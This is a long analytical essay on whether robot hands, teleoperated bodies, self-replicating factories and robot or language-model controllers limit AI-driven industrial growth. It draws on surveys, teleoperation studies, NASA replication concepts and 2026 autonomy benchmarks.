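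The risk of falling matters most when people are nearby, so it is a serious objection to humanoids that would lift patients or work in homes. In an automated factory there may be nobody to hurt. One defence of Agility Robotics' humanoid Digit, written in reply to Brooks's post, points out that physically separating robots from workers is already accepted practice. A wheeled base also removes most of the risk. Falling is therefore a problem for legged robots working near people, whereas almost any general-purpose robot needs something that works as a hand.

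### Makers do not agree on a hand

If the hand were a finished part, its makers should be building roughly the same thing. The hands in Pei's survey differ in what moves their fingers, in what they can feel and, apart from the most advanced ones, in how many joints they have:

| Hand | Driven joints | What moves the fingers | Touch sensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree Dex5-S | 22 | Motors inside the hand | On the Pro version |
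| Tesla Optimus V3 | 22, plus wrist | Tendons from the forearm | Fingertips |
| Figure 03 | About 20 | Tendons | Fingertips, with a camera in the palm |
| Xiaomi | 21 | Tendons combined with other drives | 1,500 points |
| Sanctuary AI Phoenix | 21 | Hydraulic valves | Air-pressure sensors |
| Inspire RH56 | 6 | Rigid linkages | Optional, at the fingertips |

Makers of the most advanced robot hands have settled on 20 to 22 driven joints. Xiaomi gives the clearest reason for a number in this range. It analysed 1,827 factory procedures and found that hands with 17 to 21 driven joints held objects securely 15 to 38 percent more often than hands with 6 to 15, and that going beyond 23 added little. Xiaomi sells a 21-joint hand, so this is not independent evidence.

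Even joint counts have to be read carefully. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), another survey, notes that the Shadow hand has 24 joints but only 20 that move independently, and that Inspire's page gives two figures, one twice the other. Some tendon-driven hands have more motors than joints.

Each type of drive involves trade-offs. Tendons let designers put large motors in the forearm, which keeps the fingers light and strong, but tendons rub, stretch and go slack. The makers of ORCA, an open-source tendon hand, warn that its tendons need manual tightening with prolonged use. ORCA ran for 10,000 cycles without a failure, which is about one day's work for the warehouse robot. Motors inside the hand are simpler to control and need no forearm, but they have little room to cool. Linkages are cheap and tough, but they force several joints to move together. In 2026, makers began to combine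 tendons with other drives, an arrangement Pei rates as the most complex and the hardest to maintain.

Researchers also disagree about whether a robot hand should look human. According to a review of 125 papers cited by Pei, a human-like shape does not help a robot move objects within its hand. Pei expects two kinds of hand to persist, one with 6 to 12 driven joints for industrial grasping and one with 20 to 22 for general-purpose humanoids.

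The most advanced hands are starting to converge on a number of joints, but their drives and touch sensing are still in what Utterback calls the fluid phase. A design can be copied before the field converges, so this does not prove that every current hand is inadequate. But no hand in the survey has a public record of long service under load, so a company that had to choose one today and build millions would be guessing which drive will last.

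### The argument from remote control

"The hardware is exceptional," Russ Tedrake, a roboticist at MIT, told Quanta Magazine. His evidence was teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot from a distance. Today's robots can do a great deal under human control, so he thinks the main thing missing is a better way to control them.

This argument is strong because a person who folds a towel through a robot sees only what its cameras see and acts only by sending commands to its motors. An AI that controlled the robot equally well could also fold the towel, so the body is capable of the task, however few touch sensors it has. A contributor to the forum thread *Are robotics bottlenecked on hardware or software?* argues that an affordable AI with the skill of a practised operator would make such robots hugely profitable and put billions of them to work within a few years. A commenter on the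 essay in Inference Magazine adds that people learn to operate an unfamiliar robot in hours, so an AI that could not do the same would hardly be superhuman.

Binder's examples, remote manipulators and split-hook prostheses, support this argument to different degrees. People used early manipulators to handle radioactive material from behind a shield, and many of these devices connected the operator's handle to the claw mechanically. They show that a simple claw can do delicate work, but they are weaker evidence about robots with motors and cameras, because the operator supplied the strength and could feel some of the resistance. A split hook also gives its wearer some feeling, through the cable and harness.

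Simple grippers provide more recent evidence. Fabisch, Zai El Amri and Singh (2025) point out that industrial users and robotics competition teams tend to choose parallel grippers or suction cups over human-like hands. *Universal Manipulation Interface* (2024) describes a two-finger gripper that a person holds and operates directly. People used it to wash a dirty plate, including turning the tap on and off, and to fold a sweater, which shows that neither job needs five fingers.

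Surgical robots are the most demanding example of remote control in regular use. A surgeon sits at a console and moves instruments inside the patient through small holes. *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (Liang, Thareja and colleagues, 2026) compared hand-held keyhole instruments, the da Vinci Xi surgical robot, and a remote-controlled Unitree G1 humanoid with instruments fixed to its wrists. Thirteen people with medical training moved pegs across a board and back. They took an average of 878 seconds with the hand-held instruments, 560 with the humanoid and 118 with the da Vinci, and they made the fewest errors with the da Vinci.

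A cheap humanoid thus did better than human hands, but only because the hands were holding long instruments through narrow openings. On an easier task with rubber rings, done mostly by novices, the humanoid took 75 seconds and the hand-held instruments took 64, a difference that could be due to chance. A surgeon then used the humanoid to remove the gallbladders of two live pigs, with a person assisting at the bedside. The surgeon spent 56 minutes at the controls in the first operation and 32 in the second. The team had to reposition or recalibrate the robot eight times in the first operation and four times in the second. They placed clips with hand-held instruments because no suitable clip tool fitted the robot.

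Better software could correct some of the humanoid's faults. When Liang and colleagues had the robot trace circles 80 millimetres across, it strayed from the intended radius by 10.4 millimetres on average. They attribute this mainly to errors in their model of the instruments, whose dimensions they had to measure by hand. But the experiment did not test robot hands, because the researchers had replaced them with tools.

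### How much slower people work through a robot

Few studies compare a person working through a robot with the same task done by bare hands. One of the most useful is Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Aware Bimanual Teleoperation via Conservative Value Guided Assistance*, which covers ten household tasks with 40 attempts at each. All the remote-control methods used the same two robot arms, with a two-finger gripper for four tasks and a five-fingered hand for six. One method tracked the operator through a virtual-reality system. Another used small copies of the robot arms, with motors that let the operator feel resistance. The researchers' own method also resisted movements that a neural network, trained on earlier attempts, predicted would fail. Average times in seconds for some of the tasks were:

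| Task | Bare hands | Virtual reality | Force feedback | Feedback and learned guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold a towel | 22 | 234 | 198 | 157 |
| Take out and uncap a pen | 7 | 52 | 36 | 31 |
| Pour water | 12 | 104 | 87 | 78 |
| Pass a cup between hands | 8 | 98 | 77 | 60 |
| Pick up a spoon | 19 | 328 | 192 | 174 |
| Scoop salt | 9 | 67 | 46 | 37 |
| *Successes in all ten tasks, out of 400* | *397* | *309* | *360* | *394* |

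The last row is the best evidence for the reply. With the same arms and hands, better control raised the success rate from 77 percent to nearly 99 percent, close to the rate for bare hands. So the robot's body did not cause most of the failures on these tasks.

Across all ten tasks, operators without the learned guidance took about 4 to 17 times as long as people using their hands, and operators with it still took about 4 to 9 times as long. These averages leave out failed attempts. The delay could come from the robot's fingers, its arms or the awkwardness of working at a distance, and only the last of these would disappear if an AI took over.

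*Universal Manipulation Interface* helps to separate the effect of the gripper from that of the rest of the robot system. People who held the two-finger gripper arranged cups at 48 percent of their bare-handed speed, so replacing the hand with a gripper roughly doubled the time. Controlling a robot arm with a type of 3D mouse more than tripled the time again. In a tossing task, people holding the gripper reached 64 percent of their bare-handed speed, while the operator using the mouse did not succeed once in 15 minutes. The gripper was evidently good enough for tossing, and the failure came from the arm or the mouse.

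These percentages suggest that a perfectly controlled gripper could do those two tasks at about half to two-thirds of human speed, if the robot's arm moved as well as a person's. The estimate is rough because the gripper was heavy, the times include putting the objects back between attempts, and people could feel through the handle what they were touching.

Being able to feel forces matters a great deal in tasks that involve pushing. *Universal Manipulation Exoskeleton* (2026) describes a wearable control device that passes the robot's joint forces back to the operator. With it, people flipped boxes at 71 percent of human speed, 3.3 times as fast as with the force feedback switched off. In *MimicTouch* (2023), people demonstrating a task that depends on contact produced 104 usable demonstrations an hour with their own hands, 44 when guiding the robot by hand, and 19 with a 3D mouse. Pei also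 reports a user study in which operators never managed to wipe a whiteboard or type using a control system that tracked their hands by camera and gave no force feedback.

An AI would have no remote-control device between it and the robot. It could read every force sensor directly and would not need to translate its movements from one body to another. *DEX-Mouse* (2026) found that people worked faster and succeeded more often when they wore the robot hand than when they controlled it at a distance, probably because they no longer had to do that translation mentally. Practice also narrows the gap between direct and remote control. In *A Controlled Comparison of Manual and Teleoperated Intraocular Instrument Motion* (2026), people moved a fine instrument of the kind used in eye surgery, both by hand and through a robot. By the fourth attempt they took 37 seconds by hand and 111 through the robot,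 and the difference was still shrinking by about 27 seconds with each attempt. The instrument also took a shorter path when they used the robot.

People can do some tasks almost as well through a robot as by hand. In *Robotic versus Human Teleoperation for Remote Ultrasound* (2025), one such task was keeping a blood vessel in the centre of the image. Tests with human operators can also underestimate how fast a robot body can work. *Automating Surgical Peg Transfer* (2020) compared a surgeon with an automatic controller on the same surgical robot. The controller was faster on average in two of three versions of the task, and by 32 percent in the version where one arm had to pass each block to the other.

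### Which tasks the reply covers

The remote-control argument is strongest for jobs in which the robot can see what it is handling, the object tolerates small errors and slow work is acceptable. Operators have already used existing robots for folding, pouring, scooping, opening boxes and moving parts, so these jobs don't require a new body. The argument is also strong for work with a specialized tool fixed to the arm, as the surgical robots show.

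Slowness does not rule such robots out economically. In Binder's model, robots at a tenth of human speed still allow the economy to double in about two years. At Binder's wage, a $30,000 robot working at a seventh of human speed would earn back its price in about 7,000 hours, or less than ten months of continuous work. The robot would have to last that long, however, and the teleoperation studies are too short to show whether it would. Their tasks take seconds or minutes, and even the pig operations took less than an hour each at the controls, so a robot whose fingers wear out in a month could still pass every test.

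The reply is also weak for tasks that depend on feeling what the cameras cannot see, such as finding an object in a bag or threading a nut that is out of sight. No comparison here shows a person doing these tasks through a robot at useful speed. The same is true of work that needs both a strong grip and fine finger movements, since the surgical studies used fixed tools and most of the household tasks needed little force. Better control might make up for some of this, for example by estimating contact forces from motor current. But if the controller never receives the signal it needs, more intelligence cannot recover it, and someone has to build a better hand or redesign the product so the task is no longer needed.

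The argument also assumes an AI that controls a robot as well as a person does, and a human operator draws on a lifetime of experience with touch. An operator who sees a cloth pull tight on a screen can tell roughly how hard the robot is pulling. Scott Kuindersma, formerly of Boston Dynamics, told Quanta Magazine that many of the signals needed for intelligent force control are absent from video and human demonstrations. Brooks's objection about data therefore still applies, but to the controller rather than the body. An AI might overcome it by practising on real robots.

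Nobody has measured what share of manual work existing robot bodies could do. By Binder's rule, that share determines how many times output could double before a shortage of people limited it. Zhou and colleagues tested ten tasks from daily life, which are not a sample of all manual work, so we can't estimate the share from their high success rates.

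## The view that no single robot design is needed

Nobody knows what share of manual work today's robot bodies could do, but that matters less if growth does not depend on one machine that can do everything. In Forethought's forecast, growth does not depend on such a machine, because an array of different machines reproduces as a group. Many may be humanoids at first, because engineers designed most equipment for human workers, but Forethought expects more specialized designs to take over. Binder also expects a mixture, with fixed arms in factories, driverless excavators and cranes on building sites, and large and small mobile manipulators.

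On this view, the design to copy is the whole industrial system, and most of it is already mature. Steelworks, lathes and power stations have worked for generations. Engineers would only have to replace the people who work between the machines, and they could use a different machine for each job.

### Why a robot cannot copy itself

John von Neumann, whose growth model Binder uses, also worked out how a machine could reproduce. Freitas and Zachary (1981), in a paper on lunar factories, describe his "kinematic machine", which is surrounded by spare parts. It reads instructions from a tape, picks up a part, and throws it back if it is not the one specified on the tape. Once it has built a second machine, it copies the tape into the new machine and switches it on. Von Neumann described this version only informally, but he proved that a more abstract one could reproduce.

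Von Neumann's machine relies on a supply of spare parts. A humanoid that could assemble another humanoid from a kit would match that machine, but it could not make the kit. However dexterous its hands are, it needs a furnace to smelt metal and a chip plant to make processors, so a self-copying system has to include both. *Galactic exploration by directed Self-Replicating Probes* (2012) makes the same point about spacecraft. According to the paper, a self-replicating probe would probably be a collection of different machines that can replicate only as a group, rather than something like a bacterium, as people tend to imagine.

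A 1980 NASA summer study, published as *Replicating systems concepts* (1982), proposed four phases for developing a factory that would copy itself on the Moon. In Phase A, a robot arm assembles a copy of itself from supplied parts, and the copy then has to do the same. In Phase B, the arm also assembles useful products. In Phase C, the system receives only metal bars, sheets and ingots, so it needs machines that make parts, and it has to make the parts of those machines too. In Phase D, it starts from rock and soil. The team expected Phase C to be much harder than the first two, and Phase D to be the hardest. Von Tiesenhausen and Darbro's *Self-replicating systems* proposed a 20-year programme of development and demonstration.

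### Closure, and the parts the studies left out

The share of its own parts, energy and instructions that a self-replicating system can make for itself is its closure. A factory with full closure needs nothing from outside except raw materials and sunlight or fuel. Closure is hard to reach because each machine that fills a gap needs parts of its own. Suppose a factory contains n kinds of part, and making each kind requires machines that add m new kinds on average. The full list of parts is then

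n(1 + m + m² + …) = n/(1 − m)

as long as m is less than 1. If m is 0.5, the list doubles. If m is 0.9, it grows tenfold, and if m is 1 or more, it never ends.

The NASA study cites earlier estimates of 90 to 96 percent closure for space factories that made products other than copies of themselves. The team called the remaining 4 to 10 percent "vitamin parts", such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. In its own calculation, which covered only chemical elements, the team found that a factory could get more than 90 percent of the material it needed by processing 2 to 14 kilograms of lunar soil for each kilogram of machinery. Getting all of it would take 45 kilograms for a design that used 18 elements, and nearly 3,000 for one that used 84.

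A later design has lower closure. Borgue and Hein (2020), in *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes*, estimate that a small spacecraft built with current or near-term technology could replicate 70 percent of its mass. Its microchips and other microelectronics would come from Earth.

Measuring closure by mass makes it look closer than it is, since a robot does not work at all without its chips and bearings. The amount that must be imported also grows with the number of copies being built. *Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization* (2016) warns that a small gap in closure leads to very heavy launches later. For example, if a 100-ton factory has to import 5 percent of its mass, its first copy needs 5 tons from Earth. In the tenth doubling, 512 factories each build a copy, and together the copies need 2,560 tons.

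The best argument for the third view is that the world's industrial economy already makes every kind of machine it contains. Factories on Earth can order chips and bearings from existing suppliers, and the NASA study even uses this economy as its proof that closure is possible. But the economy also depends on human labour, the one input its factories cannot make, so labour is the vitamin part of industry on Earth.

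The lunar studies do not help estimate how fast such a system would grow. Their factory doubles every year, like the economy in Binder's model, but Freitas and Zachary say they chose one year as a trial value. They also note that nobody knows the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy.

### Which machines are mature

Denain and Rivière estimate how many robots of each kind the world made in 2025, and how quickly yearly production was doubling on the trend since 2022:

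| Kind of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of production | Main uses or recent growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 3.5 years | Mostly vacuum cleaners |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years | Recent growth in military drones |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years | Electronics and car factories |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months | Inspection, security and surveillance |

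That is almost 50 million robots in a year, but about 99 percent of them are drones or wheeled robots. They show that factories can make motors, batteries and sensors cheaply and in huge numbers. They are much weaker evidence that machines could replace industrial workers, because robot vacuums do not assemble products, and drones that inspect power lines usually cannot repair them. Quadrupeds have become cheap, with entry-level models at about $1,600, but they are also used mostly to look at things.

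The robotic arm is the only machine in the table used mainly to make products, and its production grows by just 9 percent a year. Factories might be able to make arms faster if demand were higher. Engineers have had to program every motion in advance, which Binder describes as extremely expensive. If AI took over the programming, companies might want many more arms of the kind manufacturers already know how to build.

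Many of the most useful mature machines are not robots in the usual sense. Freitas and Zachary describe a 1970s system at Ingersoll-Rand, an American manufacturer, in which a central computer ran six machine tools that could make about 500 different parts. Three operators and a supervisor ran the system on each shift. Making the same parts with hand-operated machines would have taken about 30 machines and 30 operators, so each person did the work of seven or eight.

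### How far robots build robots today

Freitas and Zachary reported that in 1980 FANUC, a Japanese maker of industrial robots and machine tools, announced a plant where robots would make other robots "virtually without human intervention". The plant was to make about $70 million worth of robots and other equipment in its first year with 100 supervisory staff. FANUC expected it to produce $300 million a year within five years with 200 people, less than a tenth of the usual workforce.

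FANUC has since automated much of the work of making parts. In one building of its sheet-metal factory, which opened in 2000, robots do all the cutting, bending, welding and painting of cabinets for robot controllers, according to FANUC's *Full Automation Using ROBOTS*. FANUC's *Tsukuba Machining Factory* describes a plant from 2018 that machines robot components. Automatic vehicles link every step from the arrival of raw workpieces to inspection, and a conveyor takes the finished components to the robot factory next door.

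The extent of automation varies more in assembly. FANUC's *Introduction of Factories* says that robots carry out every process in making servo amplifiers, the units that supply controlled power to motors. But people work beside robots to assemble spindles, the rotating shafts of machine tools, and to fit heavy parts in other machines. For the robot factory, FANUC mentions automatic transport and testing but does not claim that robots do the assembly. FANUC advertises its automation so thoroughly that it would probably have said so if robots did this work.

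The newest humanoid factories are less automated. UBTECH, a Chinese maker, began production in September 2026 at a plant in Liuzhou designed to make 10,000 humanoids a year. Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026) lists the robots' jobs there as unstacking, stacking on pallets, loading and transport, alongside human staff, though headlines described robots building robots. Kanchwala (2026), in *China's UBTECH Opens World's First 10,000-Unit Humanoid Robot Factory*, reports that robots also assist with manufacturing and testing. Neither account describes humanoids assembling whole humanoids, which NASA's Phase A would require.

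The UBTECH plant also uses fixed arms, logistics vehicles and rotating workbenches. So even a company that sells humanoids uses several kinds of machine to make them, as we would expect if the third view is right. But FANUC has tried for more than four decades to remove people from robot-making, using some of the best industrial robots in the world, and people still assemble some of its machines.

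### Growth before the robots work

Forethought's first stage needs no new robot at all. Workers would wear phones or other devices with cameras and microphones, and an AI would watch what they did and advise them as they worked. It would also use the recordings to improve whole factories and to coordinate people on large projects. Forethought takes the gains it expects from better workers and better-run firms, and multiplies them by a third, from more people doing manual work:

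2 (better workers) × 3 (better-run firms) × 2 (more manual workers) = 12

It rounds this down to about ten. A tenfold rise, a little over three doublings, would bring output per worker to its limit. Further growth would then need more workers, or machines that could replace them.

Forethought bases its factor for better workers partly on pay. American labourers earn between $13 and $26 an hour, a twofold range, but comparing the lowest-paid with the highest-paid exaggerates how much the average worker could improve. Forethought also cites studies in which the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average, so a factor of two is at the upper end. An AI could use an earpiece to pass on a good worker's methods, but not strength or the feel for a tool that comes with years of practice. It might, however, plan the job better than any human worker.

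Management explains some of the threefold gap between the best firms and the average, but better machines and staff may explain some too. If good firms are productive partly because they hire good workers, Forethought has counted part of the same gain twice.

The last factor assumes that office workers whose jobs AI has taken would move into manual work. Twice as many workers do not produce twice as much if they have to share the same machines. A common rule of thumb in economics is that output rises with the two-thirds power of labour when the stock of machines stays fixed. If workers are twice as productive and twice as numerous, and better management triples the result, then

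3 × (2 × 2)^(2/3) ≈ 7.6

With more cautious factors of 1.5 for workers, 2 for firms and 1.5 for numbers, output rises only 3.4 times. Second and third shifts would use idle machines and bring the gain closer to Forethought's figure. A three- to eightfold rise seems more reasonable than a tenfold one, but even a threefold rise would be enormous and would leave far more factory capacity for building and testing robots.

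People might also refuse to take direction from an AI. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a discussion between Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation group METR and the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Lee says that an AI could in theory run a society through people with cameras and earpieces. He thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can replace people cost-effectively, but he does not think people would put up with it, and he hopes they would not. Lee also points out that much industrial knowledge is tacit. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, he thinks it might take others decades to restart the plants. An AI directing people would have an advantage here because it could learn from the experienced workers, who would still be there.

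### One task in 20

The same supply of people is behind Binder's rule that output could grow 20-fold if people still had to do one task in 20. In general, if people have to do a share h of their present work, and the workers freed from other tasks move to it, output can grow by a factor of

1/h

before labour runs short. For this to hold, "one task in 20" has to mean a twentieth of working hours. A list of tasks can be misleading, because a single item such as "fit the wiring" may take more time than ten others.

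Economists call this a problem of "weak links". In Jones and Tonetti's model of automation and growth, even an infinite amount of some tasks leaves total output finite. Binder's rule already includes such a limit, but it assumes that every product needs its full share of human work. If factories could partly make up for scarce human work with more of everything else, output could grow more than 20-fold.

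Under this rule, the exact share of work that still needs people also matters little. If it were a tenth instead of a twentieth, the economy would double a little over three times instead of a little over four. At Binder's growth rates, the lost doubling is roughly a year of growth. The objection therefore holds only if the leftover work is a large share, or if the freed workers cannot do it.

Lee argues that a robot may do 99 percent of a job in a mine in Chile, but somebody has to be at that mine for the other 1 percent. He gives similar examples from logging, telephone poles and the crawl spaces under buildings. If each machine needs help for three minutes in every hour, one person can look after 20 machines in the same hall. If the machines are at 20 remote sites, each site needs its own person and the saving disappears. The robot cells that Sickler described stop every 87 minutes on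 average. If a typical repair took ten minutes, one technician could serve about ten cells at best, and fewer whenever two stopped at once.

Lee mainly addresses whether AI could survive without people. He guesses that running a civilization without them would take tens of millions of robots, perhaps hundreds of millions. That is a serious obstacle to a fully self-sufficient AI, but a much smaller one to doubling output several times, because the world has billions of human workers.

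A more damaging possibility is that the leftover work is concentrated in the industries that have to grow fastest. The limit depends on

h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + …

where each w is an industry's share of working hours and each h is the part of those hours that only people can do. Suppose that people have to do 20 percent of the work in construction and machinery, but 2 percent elsewhere. If those two industries account for a tenth of all hours, h is 3.8 percent and output can grow 26-fold. On Binder's fastest-growing path, they make up nearly 37 percent of output. If their share of hours is the same, h rises to 8.6 percent and the limit falls to less than 12-fold.

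Engineers have been automating factories for generations, starting with whatever was easiest for machines, so the work that people still do tends to be harder to automate. It includes fitting cables, fixing jams and assembling awkward parts, often in places that change from day to day. The third view requires specialized machines to take over most of the hours people spend on this work, which they have not done so far. Cotra expects self-sufficient AI within about ten years, but she thinks mining, power construction and maintenance will require general-purpose robots, because new and surprising tasks keep coming up. Designing a separate machine for each of these tasks would also take a lot of engineering, and every new machine would need its own parts and maintenance.

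However, people may still do some tasks only because programming a robot for them costs too much. A factory that makes 50 units of a product cannot spend months teaching an arm to assemble it. AI could remove that cost without any change to the arm. People still do other tasks because no existing arm or gripper can do them at a useful speed, and those tasks would still need a new design.

To tell the two apart, someone would have to record the hours people work on each task in mining, metals, machinery, construction and power. The record would need to include how often each task comes up, whether an existing machine can do it under skilled control, whether one person could cover several sites, and how long a newcomer takes to learn it with an AI's help. Robot factories would be a good place to start. FANUC and UBTECH could publish the human hours behind each robot, including those at suppliers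 and in maintenance. If those hours fell steeply once AI controlled the factories' existing arms, the third view would look right. If they stopped falling because assembly and repair still needed people, growth would still depend on a better robot hand.

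## What robots can do without a human operator

Until someone publishes such a record, the best starting point is a set of ratings from February 2026. In *Where Autonomy Works*, another study for Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) rated how well the best available robot could do each of 14 tasks from industry, housework and navigation without human control. They considered robots of any shape but excluded machines that follow a script, which rules out most industrial arms, and machines that a person steers from a distance.

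For each task they looked at how often robots succeed, how fast they are compared with a person, what they cost, and whether the skill transfers. Transfer means doing a task with objects or in places that were not in the training data. Their evidence was published demonstrations, company figures and interviews with roboticists, so the ratings are informed judgements and not measurements. There are five categories:

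- **Early research stage:** robots have shown only fragments of the task.
- **Significant limits in lab:** robots have shown some of the skills, but under severe constraints.
- **Validated in lab:** robots can do most of what the task requires, fairly reliably, in controlled conditions.
- **Pilot deployment:** robots do the task in real use, but in few places or with a narrow scope.
- **Production deployment:** commercial robots do the task well enough to have proved their economic value.

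Only production deployment would pass the first test of a mature design, doing the work where people would use it.

### Ratings for factory work

Five of the 14 tasks are industrial:

| Task | Rating, February 2026 | Best evidence at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Pick and place items of varying weight and fragility | Production deployment | Over 99% reliable in warehouses |
| Sort packages on a conveyor belt | Validated in lab | About 95% over one hour, four times slower than a worker |
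| Insert small objects, such as keys | Significant limits in lab | Typically three to five times slower than a person |
| Connect cables inside a PC case | Significant limits in lab | Success with connectors that are easy to reach |
| Assemble IKEA furniture | Early research stage | A robot holds planks while a person drives the screws |

Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm that moves goods in and out of storage, is the main example of picking. It works at close to human speed, in an area without people, and calls for help when it cannot handle an item. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that warehouse robots of this kind are more than 99 percent reliable, and possibly 99.9 percent. Pei says a warehouse robot makes 8,000 to 10,000 grasps a day, so it would fail 80 to 100 times a day at 99 percent reliability and eight to ten times at 99.9 percent.

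*Introducing PhAIL* describes a test in which general robot models, adapted to the task, controlled a real arm to move items from one bin to another. None was close to ready for production, so a general-purpose robot had not yet matched specialized machines even at the easiest industrial job on the list.

The package-sorting result comes from an uncut, hour-long video released by the humanoid maker Figure. The robot handled boxes roughly and plastic packages gently, and turned each one so that a scanner could read the barcode. Rivière and Denain argue that a robot can make up for being slow by working 20 hours a day, but to match a person's eight-hour shift it can be at most 2.5 times slower than the person. Most of the robots in the study are three to ten times slower. A robot at a quarter of human speed, for example, does only five hours of human work in 20 hours.

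Cables are harder because they bend. In one experiment, a robot inserted four kinds of rigid connector with 100 percent success, taking 27 seconds for each. The Chinese battery maker CATL uses humanoids to plug connectors into battery packs, and claims 99 percent reliability at human speed even though the connectors hang on cables that twist and sag. Although the figure comes from the company itself, it describes a real production job and is the best evidence in the study that a humanoid can do assembly work. But the sockets on a battery pack are easy to reach, and no robot had attempted the whole PC task, which involves threading cables through a cramped case where cameras have a limited view.

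The furniture robot, from the University of California, Berkeley, worked with one type of plank, and the last plank had special handles. To earn a higher rating, a robot would have to build a model it had not trained on, taking at most four times as long as an average person.

The most varied evidence on fine work comes from Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025). The roboticist Benjie Holson had proposed a "Robot Olympics" of everyday tasks that seemed out of reach, such as using a key, spreading peanut butter and washing a greasy pan. The company reports that its robots succeeded 52 percent of the time on average and got 72 percent of the way through the tasks. Most tasks took under nine hours of demonstrations to teach. Two were physically impossible for the robots because the gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve and could not peel an orange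 without a tool.

Holson had expected the key and peanut butter tasks to require force sensing, which Physical Intelligence's robots don't have. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, he says he "wildly underestimated" what cameras and simple grippers could do. This counts against Brooks's view that robots cannot learn dexterous work without touch, but the robots still fail nearly half the time, so they have not mastered the work.

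### How robots learn a task, and why the skill does not travel

Most of these results rely on a robot foundation model. Google announced an early one, RT-2, in July 2023. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, compares it to GPT-3, the language model that showed how far broad training could go. Google's researchers took a language model that could also interpret images and trained it further on 130,000 robot demonstrations, so that it could turn a camera image and a written instruction into numbers for the gripper's position and rotation. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, reports that the largest version could issue only one to three commands a second, which is too slow for much manual work.

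The broad training does help. The Toyota Research Institute compared a pretrained model, fine-tuned for the tasks, with specialist models each trained on a single task. Over 1,800 trials on real robots and 47,000 in simulation, the pretrained model matched or beat the specialists on nearly all tasks. Physical Intelligence used its Olympic demonstrations to train a model that had previously been trained on images and text but not on robot data. That model never completed a task and got 9 percent of the way on average.

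Both comparisons show that pretraining is a better way to teach a robot a given task, but not that the robot can then do a different one. Rivière and Denain name transfer as the main bottleneck because most demonstrations feature a robot that engineers have tuned for one task in one setting. Such a robot competes with ordinary automation, which is faster and more reliable at a single fixed job. The reason to buy a general-purpose robot is to handle new parts, different buildings and unplanned jobs.

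*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, July 2026), a study from Chinese and American universities, tested 30 robot models in simulation after training them on about 100 demonstrations of most tasks. The leading model scored 22 out of 100 on a group of tasks in familiar scenes. When the researchers changed the background, lighting, clutter and objects, its score fell to 1.6, and no model scored above 7. On another group of tasks, which combined familiar skills in new ways, no model succeeded more than 1.7 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for human operators in the same simulator.

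The gap was even wider on real robots. Ten models were tested on 18 tasks using three kinds of two-armed robot, with ten attempts at each task. The best, an older Physical Intelligence model, succeeded in 12.8 percent of its attempts. Skilled people steering the same arms succeeded every time, so the arms were capable of all 18 tasks. One model stacked bowls in seven of its ten attempts, but none of the models plugged in a charger.

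A lack of transfer would matter less in a factory than elsewhere, because the factory can stay the same and every robot can share what one has learned. Recording nine hours of demonstrations for each of the 1,827 factory procedures in Xiaomi's study would take about 16,000 hours, or eight years' work for one person, which a large manufacturer could easily afford. But with nine hours of demonstrations, Physical Intelligence achieved a success rate of only about 50%, and the manufacturer would have to record some demonstrations again whenever it changed the product. On a building site, where the surroundings change every day, the approach would hardly work.

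Some skills did transfer to new homes and hardware. Physical Intelligence's robots folded 50 unfamiliar items of clothing in a new home and tidied bedrooms they had not seen before. The company's later π0.7 model folded clothes with a pair of industrial arms, although its training data showed folding only on much smaller ones, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026). Folding and tidying tolerate small errors, such as a sleeve that is a centimetre out of place. Rivière and Denain found no comparable transfer in cable work, assembly or the insertion of small parts.

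### Language models that steer robots directly

In December 2025, Physical Intelligence wrote that language models alone could not solve the problem, because people do not put physical skills into words. Nine months later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a general language model that proved able to steer a robot arm. It uses camera images to determine where the gripper should go, issues the command, then repeats the process with new images. Earlier language models could only plan the steps and leave the movements to another system.

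Astra coped well with unfamiliar scenes and corrected its own mistakes, two areas where robot models had been weak, according to 数智前线's *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (2026), an account of the 50 days after Astra's release. It put a block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, but it was weak at fine work and fitted a round puzzle piece in only two of 20.

The robotics company XDOF runs a test called Ember-0, in which a two-armed robot attempts 16 real tasks 30 times each. According to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6 percent of attempts, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2 percent two months later. GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first AI in the test to tie a knot in a rope and to spread out a T-shirt, which earlier systems had failed to do in 143 attempts.

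Specialized robot models have improved too. The best success rate on RoboDojo's simulated tasks was 8.8 percent in July. By December, a specialized model from the Chinese company Manifold AI led with 36 percent, according to 环球网's *Manifold AI流形空间登顶RoboDojo主榜 物理AI加速走向产线* (2026). Human operators reach 76 percent.

The most direct evidence on transfer to new scenes comes from Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026). Each language model controlled a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid and had five practice attempts at each of ten tasks. It then tried each task in ten new scenes, each with a different room, layout and lighting, keeping only the notes and code it had written. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, including all ten at fitting a part onto a cart delivered by a conveyor. A robot model would typically need many demonstrations to learn that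 job.

The same test also exposed large gaps. Across 90 attempts, the models got five dishes into a dishwasher rack, and none left any laundry in the washing machine. A simulator is easier than a factory in some ways, since its motors do not wear and its parts match their drawings. Another test, Robots' Last Exam, opened in November with ten scenes from real jobs such as making coffee and milk tea. GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 both scored zero on manipulation, according to 新浪科技's *具身操控双双封0* (2026).

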